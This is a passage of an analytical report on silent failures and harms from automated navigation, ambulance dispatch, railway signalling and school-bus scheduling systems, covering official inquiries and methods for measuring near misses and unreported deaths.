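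*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial routing services returned routes through the area of an active fire in Colorado, even after the researchers gave them the fire's outline and asked them to avoid it. A router that treats such areas as forbidden went around them. The tests were preliminary, and the researchers were presenting their own evacuation app, so the result is a reason for independent testing but does not show how often this happens.

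**The bridge near Bareilly.** In November 2024, three men died in northern India when their car went off an unfinished bridge, reportedly while they were following Google Maps. The Indian press reported that floods had earlier carried away part of the bridge, that the map still showed a way across, and that no barrier closed the approach. The case is very close to the bridge example at the start of this report, and it resembles the 2022 death of Philip Paxson in North Carolina, over which his family sued Google. Police reportedly named four engineers from the state's public works department and an unidentified Google Maps official in their case, but this is an accusation, not a finding of guilt. Google could have corrected the map if someone had reported the gap. The road authority could have put up a barrier, which would also have stopped drivers who had no app.

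**False closures in Germany and Scotland.** In late May 2025, on the Ascension Day weekend, Google Maps showed open German motorways as closed, and thousands of drivers left for secondary roads. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (2026) says that Google listed its sources as public authorities, outside suppliers and users' reports, but never said which was at fault. The system therefore lacked a reliable check on a closure before it took effect. A steady stream of phones moving at normal speed along a "closed" road would be good evidence that it is open.

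In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly marked the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and diverted drivers, including some in motorhomes and one in a large coach, onto a single-track lane with no passing places. One resident's ten-minute drive took nearly 45 minutes, and residents feared that an ambulance or fire engine couldn't get through. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, announced that the A9 was open, but it had no power to change the map. Google removed the closures and blamed a technical problem, but didn't say what had caused it.

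**Warnings from Arizona.** *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026), an article about the Mojave detour, mentions that an Arizona sheriff again warned people about Google Maps in summer 2026. In March 2025 a different Arizona office, the Yavapai County Sheriff's Office (YCSO), reported that drivers trying to get around a closed stretch of Interstate 40 had become stuck in snow and mud on back roads. Several had driven around barricades and past "road closed" signs, and the office said that blaming the GPS was "no excuse" (*ANOTHER SNOWSTORM AND MORE ISSUES WITH STRANDED DRIVERS, IGNORED SIGNS*, YCSO, 2025). Where GPS had recommended the way through, the route evidently did not reflect the closure, but the county had marked it on the road and the drivers could have turned back.

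### Driver error or design error

Lin and colleagues thought it wrong to blame the users alone. They believed designers have a responsibility to help people avoid errors, especially errors this serious. Devices typically offered a general reminder to watch the road, a kind of warning known to be ineffective. Drivers who are new to an area also have little to judge a route by. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay".

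They therefore wanted the software to use the information it could obtain. If 20 centimetres of rain has fallen in the past day, a router shouldn't send an ordinary car down a dirt road. It should give a lorry a route that fits its height, and warn anyone who picks "shortest path" if the route crosses unsafe country. A designer can make such a change once and protect every later driver, including those who are tired or lost.

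The main argument for giving drivers more responsibility is that they can see the road. No supplier can record every flood and snowdrift in time. The Arizona search-and-rescue coordinator advises drivers to turn around if a suggested road becomes rough, which works whatever the error in the map.

Johannes Schöning, who co-wrote the 2017 study, later led the Swiss project behind *Traffic jam by GPS*, and that project also favours giving drivers more responsibility. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, closing one street tends to push cars into the next neighbourhood, so the researchers want apps to tell drivers about a route's effects and let them choose. A lorry driver could then choose between going through a quiet residential area and spending ten more minutes in a jam. The researchers also want changes to the routing itself.

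Information is likely to work best when the person who receives it is the one in danger, because few people would knowingly risk a night in the snow to save ten minutes. It protects residents less well, because a lorry driver who acts on it loses the ten minutes and somebody else benefits. It would not have helped at Bareilly unless news of the missing section had reached Google.

How much blame a driver deserves also depends on what the driver could see in time. The people who drove around barricades in Yavapai County had a clear warning and ignored it. A driver who reaches an unmarked gap in a bridge at night may have a second or two to react. News reports don't provide enough evidence to show which situation is more common, but they include both, so neither the app nor the driver can be blamed in every case.

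A driverless car has no driver to watch the road. Lin and colleagues predicted that road attributes, rules of use and weather data would become more important in automated vehicles. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 of Waymo's robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

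## Official inquiries: four failures of dispatch and scheduling reconstructed

News reports can show that a driver followed a bad route, but they rarely explain why the software produced it. Official investigators can often find out, because they can question staff, read design documents and sometimes rerun the software. They did so after an ambulance dispatch system broke down in London in 1992, after a Welsh railway lost its temporary speed limits in 2017, and after school buses in Kentucky brought children home late at night in 2023. In the fourth case, Boston withdrew its 2017 plan for new school start times before using it, so investigators had no failure to examine.

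### London, October 1992

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service let a computer choose which ambulance to send. Staff had used the dispatch system for months, but they had paper printouts as a backup and could correct a vehicle's status or override the computer's choice. That morning managers took away the printouts, merged three divisions into one, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the computer's proposals. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written by a team of three led by the head of another ambulance service, describes what followed.

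The software looked for the nearest free ambulance, so it needed almost perfect data on where each vehicle was and whether it was free. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Some messages were lost in radio black spots or at busy times. Some crews pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

Suppose ambulance A becomes free two streets from a new call, but the message saying so doesn't get through. The software sends ambulance B from several miles away. The failure is silent because nothing on the screen marks it as a mistake. The next caller near B's base also gets a distant ambulance. The first caller rings again to ask where the ambulance is, and if the software doesn't link the two calls, it may send ambulance C to the same address.

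The inquiry found that errors of this kind fed on each other in several ways:

- Wrong choices left fewer ambulances free, and the software took longer to search for more distant ones.
- When the data didn't fit together, the software produced "exception messages" for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the whole system.
- People who were still waiting rang back, and there were too few staff to answer. Average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes on 26 October.
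- Crews grew frustrated, which may have led to more missing or wrong status reports.

London's software therefore raised plenty of alarms, but it didn't rank them by urgency, and the oldest scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer. The inquiry thought this had probably increased the number of emergencies with no ambulance on the way.

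The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on those two days, and that "overall the system did what it had been designed to do". On 28 October the Health Secretary told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992), and ambulance managers suggested that the two days had been unusually busy. But the inquiry found that crews carried fewer patients on each day than the October average, and that calls were only 6% above average after allowing for the extra repeat calls. Managers had also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this, and judged that any misuse would have been only one of many causes.

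The service's own fault list was a clearer warning. When the system went live, 81 of the 1,513 problems that staff had reported were still open. Two were classed as faults that would stop the system working in real operations until fixed.

On the afternoon of 27 October staff went back to the earlier mixture of computer and paper. This worked until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the system locked up. Three weeks earlier a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent, and the memory had now run out. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the switchover for the paperless version of the system, and nobody had tested it with printers attached. Staff played back recordings of the calls to check that they hadn't missed any, then changed to pen and paper.

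The crash caused little disruption, partly because few people call an ambulance at that hour. It was also impossible to overlook, whereas on 26 October the computer had kept proposing ambulances all day, which made it harder for staff to decide to stop using it.

Press reports linked the breakdown to as many as 20 deaths, and a trade union said that the computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry said that only a coroner's court could decide whether the breakdown had caused any deaths. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and none had concluded that the ambulance service could be blamed for a death. The inquiry asked news organisations to make this clear.

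This doesn't show that nobody died because of the delays. The count of 26 begins almost a year before the breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the cases concern those two days. Just before the inquiry's findings came out, The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown. The inquiry wrote in one passage that no coroner had blamed the service, and in another that no coroner had found that a late ambulance caused a death. These are different claims, because a delay can shorten a life without anyone deserving blame for it.

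Some deaths may also have been untraced harms because doctors attributed them to illness without mentioning the delay. Researchers could have looked for such deaths by comparing survival on those two days with survival on ordinary days, but the inquiry relied on the coroners. Neither the figure of 20 deaths nor a figure of zero has been proven.

### Wales, October 2017

Drivers on the Cambrian lines in Wales follow a screen in the cab instead of signals beside the track. The screen shows the train's permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which a control centre in Machynlleth sends by radio. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force on the coastal part of the line, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

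On the night of 19 October the control centre stopped sending these limits, and nobody there knew until the next morning. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's independent investigator of railway accidents, explains how this happened in its report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

One computer sent instructions to the trains, and a second stored the temporary limits and displayed them to the signallers, the staff who control train movements. Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the first computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it detected a conflict. The restart erased the temporary limits from its memory. The second computer should have sent them again but didn't, probably because a corrupted database had stopped the part of its program that handled the limits.

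That same part of the program also updated the signallers' screen, so the screen still showed what it had before the restart, with a green flag marking every limit as applied. Signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before they let trains run again, and anyone who did would have found that the two matched. The software should also have blocked the button for resuming service if the limits were missing, but the same fault left it active.

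Trains started running at 7:17 the next morning. The first three drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 a fourth train, heading for a level crossing, went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. If a train comes into view 200 metres from a crossing, a person there has 24 seconds to get clear if the train is travelling at 30 km/h, but 9 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

Nobody was hurt. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017* (2018), the fourth driver mentioned to the signaller that his display was not taking account of the temporary speed limits. A technician then discovered that the control centre wasn't sending the limits to any train.

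This is a model case of a silent near miss because the danger was serious and almost nothing showed it. An error message appeared briefly, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. RAIB thought staff probably wouldn't have understood it anyway, since neither their training nor the manual mentioned it. A walker at the crossing might have thought the train was going fast, but would have had no reason to suspect a missing speed limit. The fault was discovered because a driver knew what the display should have shown and reported the difference. If he had said nothing, staff would probably have found the fault the next time they tried to enter a temporary limit by hand, and trains would have kept passing the crossings too fast until then.

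#### Why the safety check didn't work

European standards required the system to keep trains within their speed limits with the highest of four levels of reliability, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The storage computer met only the second-lowest level. Its designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference, and this is reasonable if the screen and the transfer of limits fail independently. The chance that the limits go missing without anyone noticing is:

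P(missing and unnoticed) = P(transfer fails) × P(screen is wrong, given that the transfer fails)

Suppose, for illustration, that the limits go missing once in 1,000 restarts, and that the check fails to reveal a problem equally often. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. But on the Cambrian lines one fault caused both failures, so when the limits went missing, the check was almost certain to fail too. The limits would then go missing unnoticed once in 1,000 restarts, or about once in 90 years. These odds would be the same even if the signallers made the check perfectly every time.

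Several organisations had missed this. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, based its safety documents on a similar system, still in development, for a French high-speed line. The French project later switched to a type of memory that keeps the limits through a restart, so that maintenance staff would not have to check them each time. The switch removed a danger that nobody had noticed, but the Welsh system kept the old design.

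An independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised its most serious grade of query because it had seen no full independent assessment of the storage system. It closed the query after the supplier sent a review that the French railway had carried out before the design changed. Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the safety documents and missed the flaw. RAIB could find these decisions, which data on train speeds would not have revealed, because they were on paper.

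RAIB describes the corrupted database only as the probable cause, because staff restoring the service deleted the database and allowed the event log to be overwritten. Nobody had told them what to keep. RAIB also had to rely on Hitachi STS, which had taken over the supplier, to work out how the old software functioned and build a replica of the system in France for testing. Hitachi STS had an interest in the results, although RAIB did ask for further tests after seeing the first set.

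### Jefferson County, August 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, had too few bus drivers, so it hired a routing company, AlphaRoute, to find school start times and bus routes that would need fewer drivers. The new start times and routes began on 9 August 2023, the first day of school, along with a plan that gave families more choice of schools. WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service* reported that some children got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district cancelled school for a week.

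The district's board then paid a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, to investigate. *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* traces part of the trouble to a spreadsheet in which AlphaRoute asked the district for the assumptions behind the plan. The district put question marks after several of its answers, and AlphaRoute later recorded figures that made the schedule tighter.

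| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each child to get on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school or transfer point | Probably 5–10 minutes at schools | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools, which draw pupils from a wide area |

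A few seconds matter because a bus repeats each action many times. Take a run with 15 stops and 50 children:

- With the district's figures, stopping and boarding take 15 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes.
- With AlphaRoute's figures, they take 15 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes.

If the district's guesses were right, this bus would fall nearly 12 minutes behind on each run and 35 minutes behind over three. District figures from January 2024 show that 324 of the 564 afternoon buses had to make four or five runs, so a delay at one school could affect several others.

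Some long waits didn't count as delays. The plan allowed buses to reach a school up to 40 minutes after lessons ended, although some district staff told Prismatic that they had meant this only for exceptional cases. A magnet-school pupil who finished at 4:20 p.m. could therefore wait until 5:00, ride for 90 minutes and get home at 6:30. Because this trip stayed within the limits on both waiting and riding time, an optimiser applying those limits would not report it as a problem.

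The district also lacked good data on how many children rode the buses. It gave AlphaRoute a list of every child entitled to ride, and one district leader told Prismatic that they relied on "gut feeling" about ridership. If many of those children never ride, the plan sends buses to places that don't need them.

People warned of problems before the first day. In Prismatic's survey, 77% of school principals said they had many concerns when they first saw the routes. Several days before 9 August, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. This was not a silent failure in the sense used here, because the people in charge had a written warning, although the list didn't show how far the delays would spread.

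In the first days, AlphaRoute and the superintendent blamed district staff for adding about 5,000 stops without allowing enough time for them. Prismatic concluded that staff had added those stops because AlphaRoute's plan had overlooked thousands of children, including nearly every student at two schools. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that this was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

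They also disagreed about dates. Prismatic found that AlphaRoute delivered the final routes on 17 July, though the district had first expected them by May. Hanlon said that his company delivered a complete plan in May and that the district then asked for another using new data. Emails obtained by Louisville Public Media show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June and that the plans were ready on 7 July. The emails support AlphaRoute's account of the summer, but they don't show whether the May plan would have worked.

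Hanlon also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because the firm advises school districts on start times and bus routes. Prismatic replied that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software, and that it had disclosed its work for a Maryland district when it bid for the audit. The objection deserves some weight, because the audit uses that district as a favourable comparison and several board members wanted to hire Prismatic to help with the next year's routes.

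Prismatic blamed both the district's central office and AlphaRoute, whose work it called "sub-optimal", according to WHAS11. WHAS11's *'I think we have improved'* reported that the superintendent agreed with most of the findings but called some of them inaccurate. The published accounts don't settle the argument about missing stops, though comparing the July plan with the list of students could. The case against the district's leaders doesn't depend on the answer, because they started the plan despite having a list of schools where they expected late buses.

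Prismatic's evidence has limits too. Few staff had kept notes of meetings or recorded the reasons for decisions, so the auditors often had to rely on people's memories. Some interviewees feared retaliation from the district, and a few were reluctant to hand over data.

### Boston, December 2017

Boston's public schools had used a similar approach six years earlier. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an optimiser for the district's start times, whose aims included later starts for teenagers and lower bus costs. In December 2017 the district announced new times for the following school year. Most schools would have changed their hours, and some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 a.m.

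Many parents objected because young children would have had to get up very early and finish school in the early afternoon, while their parents were still at work. After protests at public meetings, the superintendent withdrew the plan before the end of the month. No official inquiry examined the episode, so there is less evidence about it than about the other three.

The parents didn't need to understand the optimiser, because they could compare the start times with their own working days, and the district had published the times months before they would take effect. Jefferson County's start times were public too, and its school board discussed them. But according to Prismatic, the presentations to the board contained little about the trade-offs behind the schedule. A parent who saw a 9:40 start time couldn't have known that the buses would arrive on time only if each child boarded in five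 seconds.

The people who object at public meetings may not be those with the most to lose. When Boston withdrew the plan, the old timetable stayed in place, including early starts for many teenagers. Boston's experience shows that people can stop a plan when they can see how it will affect them, but not that the old timetable was better for children overall.

### Alarms, intervention and accountability

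| Case | Was there an alarm? | Could a named person intervene? | Who was found answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Yes, but too many, and none for a wrong choice that looked normal | Control-room staff could in principle, but managers had removed the paper records and the option to override | Mainly managers; the chairman resigned |
| Wales | Only a brief message in an unstaffed room | Signallers could hold trains, but their screen gave them no reason to | Nobody was blamed; Network Rail and Hitachi STS received recommendations |
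| Jefferson County | Yes, from principals and in a written list | District leaders could have postponed the plan | The district and AlphaRoute, though AlphaRoute disputes the findings |
| Boston | Yes, from parents after the announcement | The superintendent could withdraw the plan, and did | The district had to answer to parents before anyone was harmed |

An alarm helped only when it reached someone with the power and enough time to act. In Louisville the principals could see that the routes were too long, but they couldn't postpone them. In London the control-room staff had spent months correcting the computer's choices, then lost the means to do so on the day they most needed it. The Welsh driver had no control over the signalling system, but he could talk directly to someone who did. Boston's superintendent had the most time, since the new hours were not due to start until the next school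 year.

The inquiries explained decisions better than they imposed consequences for them. The chairman of the London Ambulance Board resigned as the report came out, according to The Independent. In *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), a radio interview listed by Learning on Screen, he accepted responsibility for the board's failure but said that it had questioned managers and been assured that the system was ready. The inquiry, however, found that the chief executive had set the budget and the original deadline without discussing them with the board, and that the board had neither received nor apparently sought enough information to do its job.

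RAIB doesn't assign blame or liability, and it warns readers not to use its report for that purpose. This may make people more willing to talk, and RAIB notes that all the organisations cooperated freely. But it also means that an organisation can explain a serious mistake in detail without facing any penalty for it. RAIB instead made five recommendations. According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), the rail regulator closed the last two in March 2024, more than six years after the trains ran without their limits. Soon after the incident, though, staff in Wales began entering the limits by hand and checking them with a test train after every restart.

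An inquiry also depends on who orders it. The health authority that commissioned the London inquiry was responsible for overseeing the ambulance service, and Jefferson County's board commissioned an audit of its own district. Both sets of investigators still criticised the bodies that had hired them. The London team said it would have expected the health authority to order an independent technical review before the system went live. The Health Secretary had asked for the London inquiry, but otherwise neither body had to commission a full investigation.

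### Why inquiries rarely follow when nobody is hurt

A near miss may leave no trace, especially when the software has recorded it as normal, whereas a death usually leaves a body, a police file and relatives who want an explanation. Even if somebody notices a near miss, an organisation has to fund an investigation and preserve the evidence before it knows whether there is anything to learn. Jefferson County's audit cost $224,913, according to WHAS11, and the district ordered it only after thousands of families had seen the buses fail.

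How closely a failure is investigated can depend on chance. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, attributes the long federal investigation and extensive press coverage to the severity of the crash and the fact that it was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. Investigators found, among other things, that the software kept changing its classification of her and delayed emergency action for a second to avoid false alarms. Uber also had no formal safety plan for its tests.

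Police calculated that Herzberg would have crossed safely if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet (about 64 centimetres). Uber's software and safety arrangements would have been just as defective, but with no death to investigate, the only record of the event might have been a few seconds of data on the company's computers.

The Welsh incident received a full investigation partly because railways have a permanent body to learn from such events. Even so, Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB to investigate Cambrian line ERTMS failure* (2018) reported the start of the investigation only in February 2018, four months after the incident, when the most useful records had already gone. Lin and colleagues, who collected news stories about navigation accidents, could find no official database even for fatal crashes. Confidential reporting schemes can capture some of the unrecorded near misses, but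 only those that somebody has noticed.

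## Measuring near misses and harms that nobody reported

An inquiry starts only after somebody notices that something went wrong. To find harms that nobody noticed, researchers can count risky moments such as hard braking, or compare deaths on days with and without disrupted traffic. They can also offer witnesses a confidential way to report what they saw. US regulators require some companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but only when there was physical contact.

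### How to count risky moments

Surrogate safety measures are useful because most roads have too few crashes to show how safe they are. A local street may go for years without a crash and still be dangerous. Two standard measures describe how close road users came to hitting each other.

Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For one vehicle following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 10, has a time-to-collision of 30/10 = 3 seconds.

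Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a cyclist leaves part of a junction 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. This counts as a close call even if nobody braked and the two were never on course to collide.

Both measures usually require cameras or sensors at fixed places, whereas hard braking can be detected from a record of the vehicle's speed alone. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) report that Google's researchers count any slowing of more than 3 metres per second squared as hard braking. A car that slows at that rate from 50 km/h stops in about 4.6 seconds and travels about 32 metres. Drivers can brake more than twice as hard on a dry road, so the count includes many firm stops that were never near misses.

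If a driver stops a metre short of the gap at the washed-out bridge, the car may well record hard braking, but there is no post-encroachment time to measure because no other road user is there. Hard-braking data would miss the worst outcome, in which the driver never sees the gap and so doesn't brake.

### Hard braking and crashes in two states

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. Most of the team work at Google, and the others are at Stanford, HEC Montréal and Virginia Tech. They took braking data from cars connected to Android Auto, which shows phone apps on the car's display, while the drivers were using navigation. They compared these data with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia.

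They used a negative binomial model, a standard tool for crash counts. It starts from the amount of driving on a segment and multiplies it by a crash rate that depends on the road:

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(b₀ + b₁ × log(hard-braking rate) + other road features)

The other features include road type, the number of lanes and whether the segment contains a ramp. The simpler Poisson model assumes that crash counts vary around their average only as much as chance would make them. Real counts vary more, because two roads that look the same in a database can differ in ways nobody has measured. The negative binomial model adds a parameter for this extra variation.

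The number b₁ was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with a 17% higher crash rate in Virginia and a 1.4% higher one in California. A tenfold increase in hard braking goes with a crash rate 70% higher in Virginia and 5% higher in California. Both links are statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but with so many segments even an effect as tiny as California's can be significant. The researchers suggest that traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the difference between the states, but they didn't test this.

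Arora and Li illustrate the method with a merge between two freeways near San Francisco, which had a crash about every six weeks for a decade and a hard-braking rate about 70 times the average for California freeways. This example is weaker support than it looks, because in the California model a 70-fold difference in braking predicts only about 9% more crashes, while the presence of a ramp predicts about three and a half times as many crashes. The researchers also seem to have picked this merge because of its crash record. A better test would be to pick the segments with the most hard braking and count how many had an unusually high number of crashes.

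Hard braking can't be converted into crashes at a fixed rate. The averages in the study imply about 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on California's local roads, but only about 600 on its controlled-access highways. A router that only minimised hard braking would therefore tend to treat those highways as safer than they are.

#### More data, with gaps on quiet roads

Hard braking is useful as a measure mainly because it happens often. Li and colleagues found it on 18 times as many road segments as had recorded crashes. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash figures are monthly counts over several years, so they appear to have compared one month of braking with a typical month of crashes. The ratio would have been smaller if they had counted every segment with a crash in the past ten years.

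The mismatch in dates also weakens the claim that hard braking is a "leading" indicator, one that warns of crashes before they happen. Most of the crashes in the study happened before the braking. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can therefore only pick up causes that stay much the same for years, such as a road's layout. To show that braking predicts crashes, they would need to measure braking in one year and count crashes in the next. A separate study, *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026), also concludes that such data can give early signs of higher risk and complement crash records.

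Hard-braking data is also harder to interpret on quiet roads. Segments with no recorded hard braking had a slightly higher crash rate than those with the lowest nonzero amount, because many had too little traffic for any to be recorded. A zero can therefore mean that a road is safe or that hardly anyone drove on it. The drivers in news reports of strandings were often on quiet roads like these.

Crash rates are also hard to calculate without knowing how many cars use a road. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) reports that engineers in Ohio had measured traffic on only 31% of 408,304 road segments, and that most of the rest were local roads. The study estimated the missing traffic and found that doubling the traffic raises the number of crashes by only 40% to 62%, depending on the type of road. Li and colleagues assumed that crashes double when traffic doubles, which could distort their comparison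 of busy and quiet roads.

### What a navigation company can see

At least one navigation company has used hard braking to choose routes. Dicker (2021), in *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI*, announced that Google Maps would identify places where drivers tend to brake sharply and suggest other routes where it could. The company trained its software on data from cars' displays as well as phone sensors, because a phone falling into a cupholder can look like a car braking. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* (2021) reports that Google drew on research by the university's Feng Guo for the feature. Guo later co-wrote the 2026 study.

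Dicker said the change could eliminate more than 100 million hard-braking events a year. This was a company forecast about braking rather than injuries. It is unclear whether the feature still runs, because Li and colleagues describe safer routing as a possible use of hard-braking data. Arora and Li say Google is working to offer the data to road agencies as part of a product called Roads Management Insights.

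Google can therefore see signs of danger on roads where the authorities have recorded no crashes, and it can check the effects of its own recommendations. It gave no crash figures for its ten-city trial of moving cars off congested roads. Measuring hard braking on the roads that gained traffic would have been a quick, if imperfect, safety check. Neha Arora worked on both the trial and the hard-braking research.

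The same data might reveal the missing bridge. If several cars braked hard at the same spot and then turned round, that would be a strong reason to check the road. Dicker gives a similar example, in which sudden braking at one time of day reveals glare from a low sun. But someone would have to look for the pattern before the data are anonymised. Li and colleagues used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether any one person's trip is in the data. This is a sensible protection, but it would also hide a single driver's near miss on an empty road.

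### Deaths on marathon days

Hard-braking data can't reveal the harm from a late ambulance, because the patient's condition worsens without any sudden movement. Researchers can look for that harm with a natural experiment, in which an outside event delays one group of people but not a similar group.

*Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2017) used road closures for races in 11 US cities between 2002 and 2012. It compared patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest on race days with those admitted on the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

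| | Race days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 1,145 | 11,074 |
| Died within 30 days | 323 | 2,757 |
| Share who died | 28.2% | 24.9% |

Ambulances that picked up patients before noon took 4.4 minutes longer to reach hospital on race days, an increase of about a third. There was no such delay in the evening, after the roads had reopened. Patients had similar characteristics and received similar treatment on both kinds of day. The difference in deaths also held among people with five or more chronic conditions, who were unlikely to have been running. Delay is therefore the most plausible explanation for the difference in deaths, though the study couldn't show how long each patient who died had waited.

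If patients on race days had died at the ordinary rate, about 285 would have died instead of 323, so the excess is about 38. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 69.

Nobody can say which 38 patients these were. A doctor looking at one case sees an elderly person who had a heart attack and died some days later, as about a quarter of such patients do anyway. On these figures, the chance that a given death on a race day was one of the excess deaths is 38/323, or about 12%. A coroner who asked separately about each death whether the closures had probably caused it would answer no all 323 times. Each answer would be reasonable, but together they would miss about 38 deaths. The coroners who examined deaths after London's ambulance failure in 1992 faced the same difficulty.

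The excess would have been just as hard to see in one city on one day. A city averaged 10 to 11 of these patients per race day, so the closures added about a third of a death per race day. Chance alone typically makes the number of deaths in a group that size vary by more than one from day to day. The researchers could detect the effect only by combining over a hundred race days.

#### Using the method on software

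Researchers could use the same design to study automated decisions, even though a marathon is a planned event and no software chose the closures. A patient is equally late whether the cause is a race, a badly timed traffic light or the wrong choice of ambulance. Researchers would need to know when the software changed, and the timing would have to be unrelated to how ill people were. A city that introduces new dispatch software district by district could meet these conditions. So could Google's trial, which switched the new routing on and off on different days, if researchers matched those days with ambulance and hospital records.

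Faults, especially silent ones, are harder to study because nobody knows when they began. Old map versions and software logs might show the dates, if the company has kept them. Some known faults are also hard to study. The false motorway closures in Germany in 2025 fell on a holiday weekend, when the traffic and the people on the road were already unusual, and the closures on Scotland's A9 probably affected too few patients to study.

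Simply comparing patients who had long journeys with those who had short ones is less reliable. *The Tradeoff between Travel Time from Home to Hospital* found that travel time had a strong effect on deaths within 30 days among heart-attack patients in the Rome area. But *Association between prehospital time and outcome of trauma patients*, a study of 24,365 injured people in four Asian countries, found no significant link between ambulance response time and deaths over the same period. Delay may matter less for many injuries than for a blocked artery. Crews may also hurry most for the people closest to death, which would make fast journeys look more dangerous than they are. Marathon studies avoid much of this problem because road closures delay people regardless of how ill they are.

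The marathon study included only people admitted to hospital, so it left out anyone who died at home or in the street while waiting for help.

### Confidential reports from people who noticed

Statistics can show that delays cause deaths without showing what went wrong in any one case. Someone who was there may know what went wrong, but may also have reasons to keep quiet.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

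The US Federal Aviation Administration then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who sent it for details, and remove anything that identifies them. They publish many of the anonymous reports in a database and send out alerts about urgent hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

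Britain's railways have a similar scheme called CIRAS, which began in Scotland in 1996 and became national after a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. A worker reports a concern to CIRAS, whose staff remove identifying details, send the report to the company responsible, and pass the company's answer back to the worker. CIRAS offers no immunity from punishment, so the worker's protection depends on CIRAS keeping their name secret.

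The American scheme has collected well over a million reports, on hazards such as confusing charts, similar call signs and planes at the wrong altitude. CIRAS often receives reports about tiredness and shift patterns, which managers may not see in accident figures. The benefit of these reports is hard to measure because nobody can count the crashes they prevented, and a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. In November 2018, between the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, US pilots reported that the plane had unexpectedly pitched down, and one captain called its flight manual inadequate. Those incidents may not have had the same cause as the crashes, but the complaint about the manual concerned a real problem.

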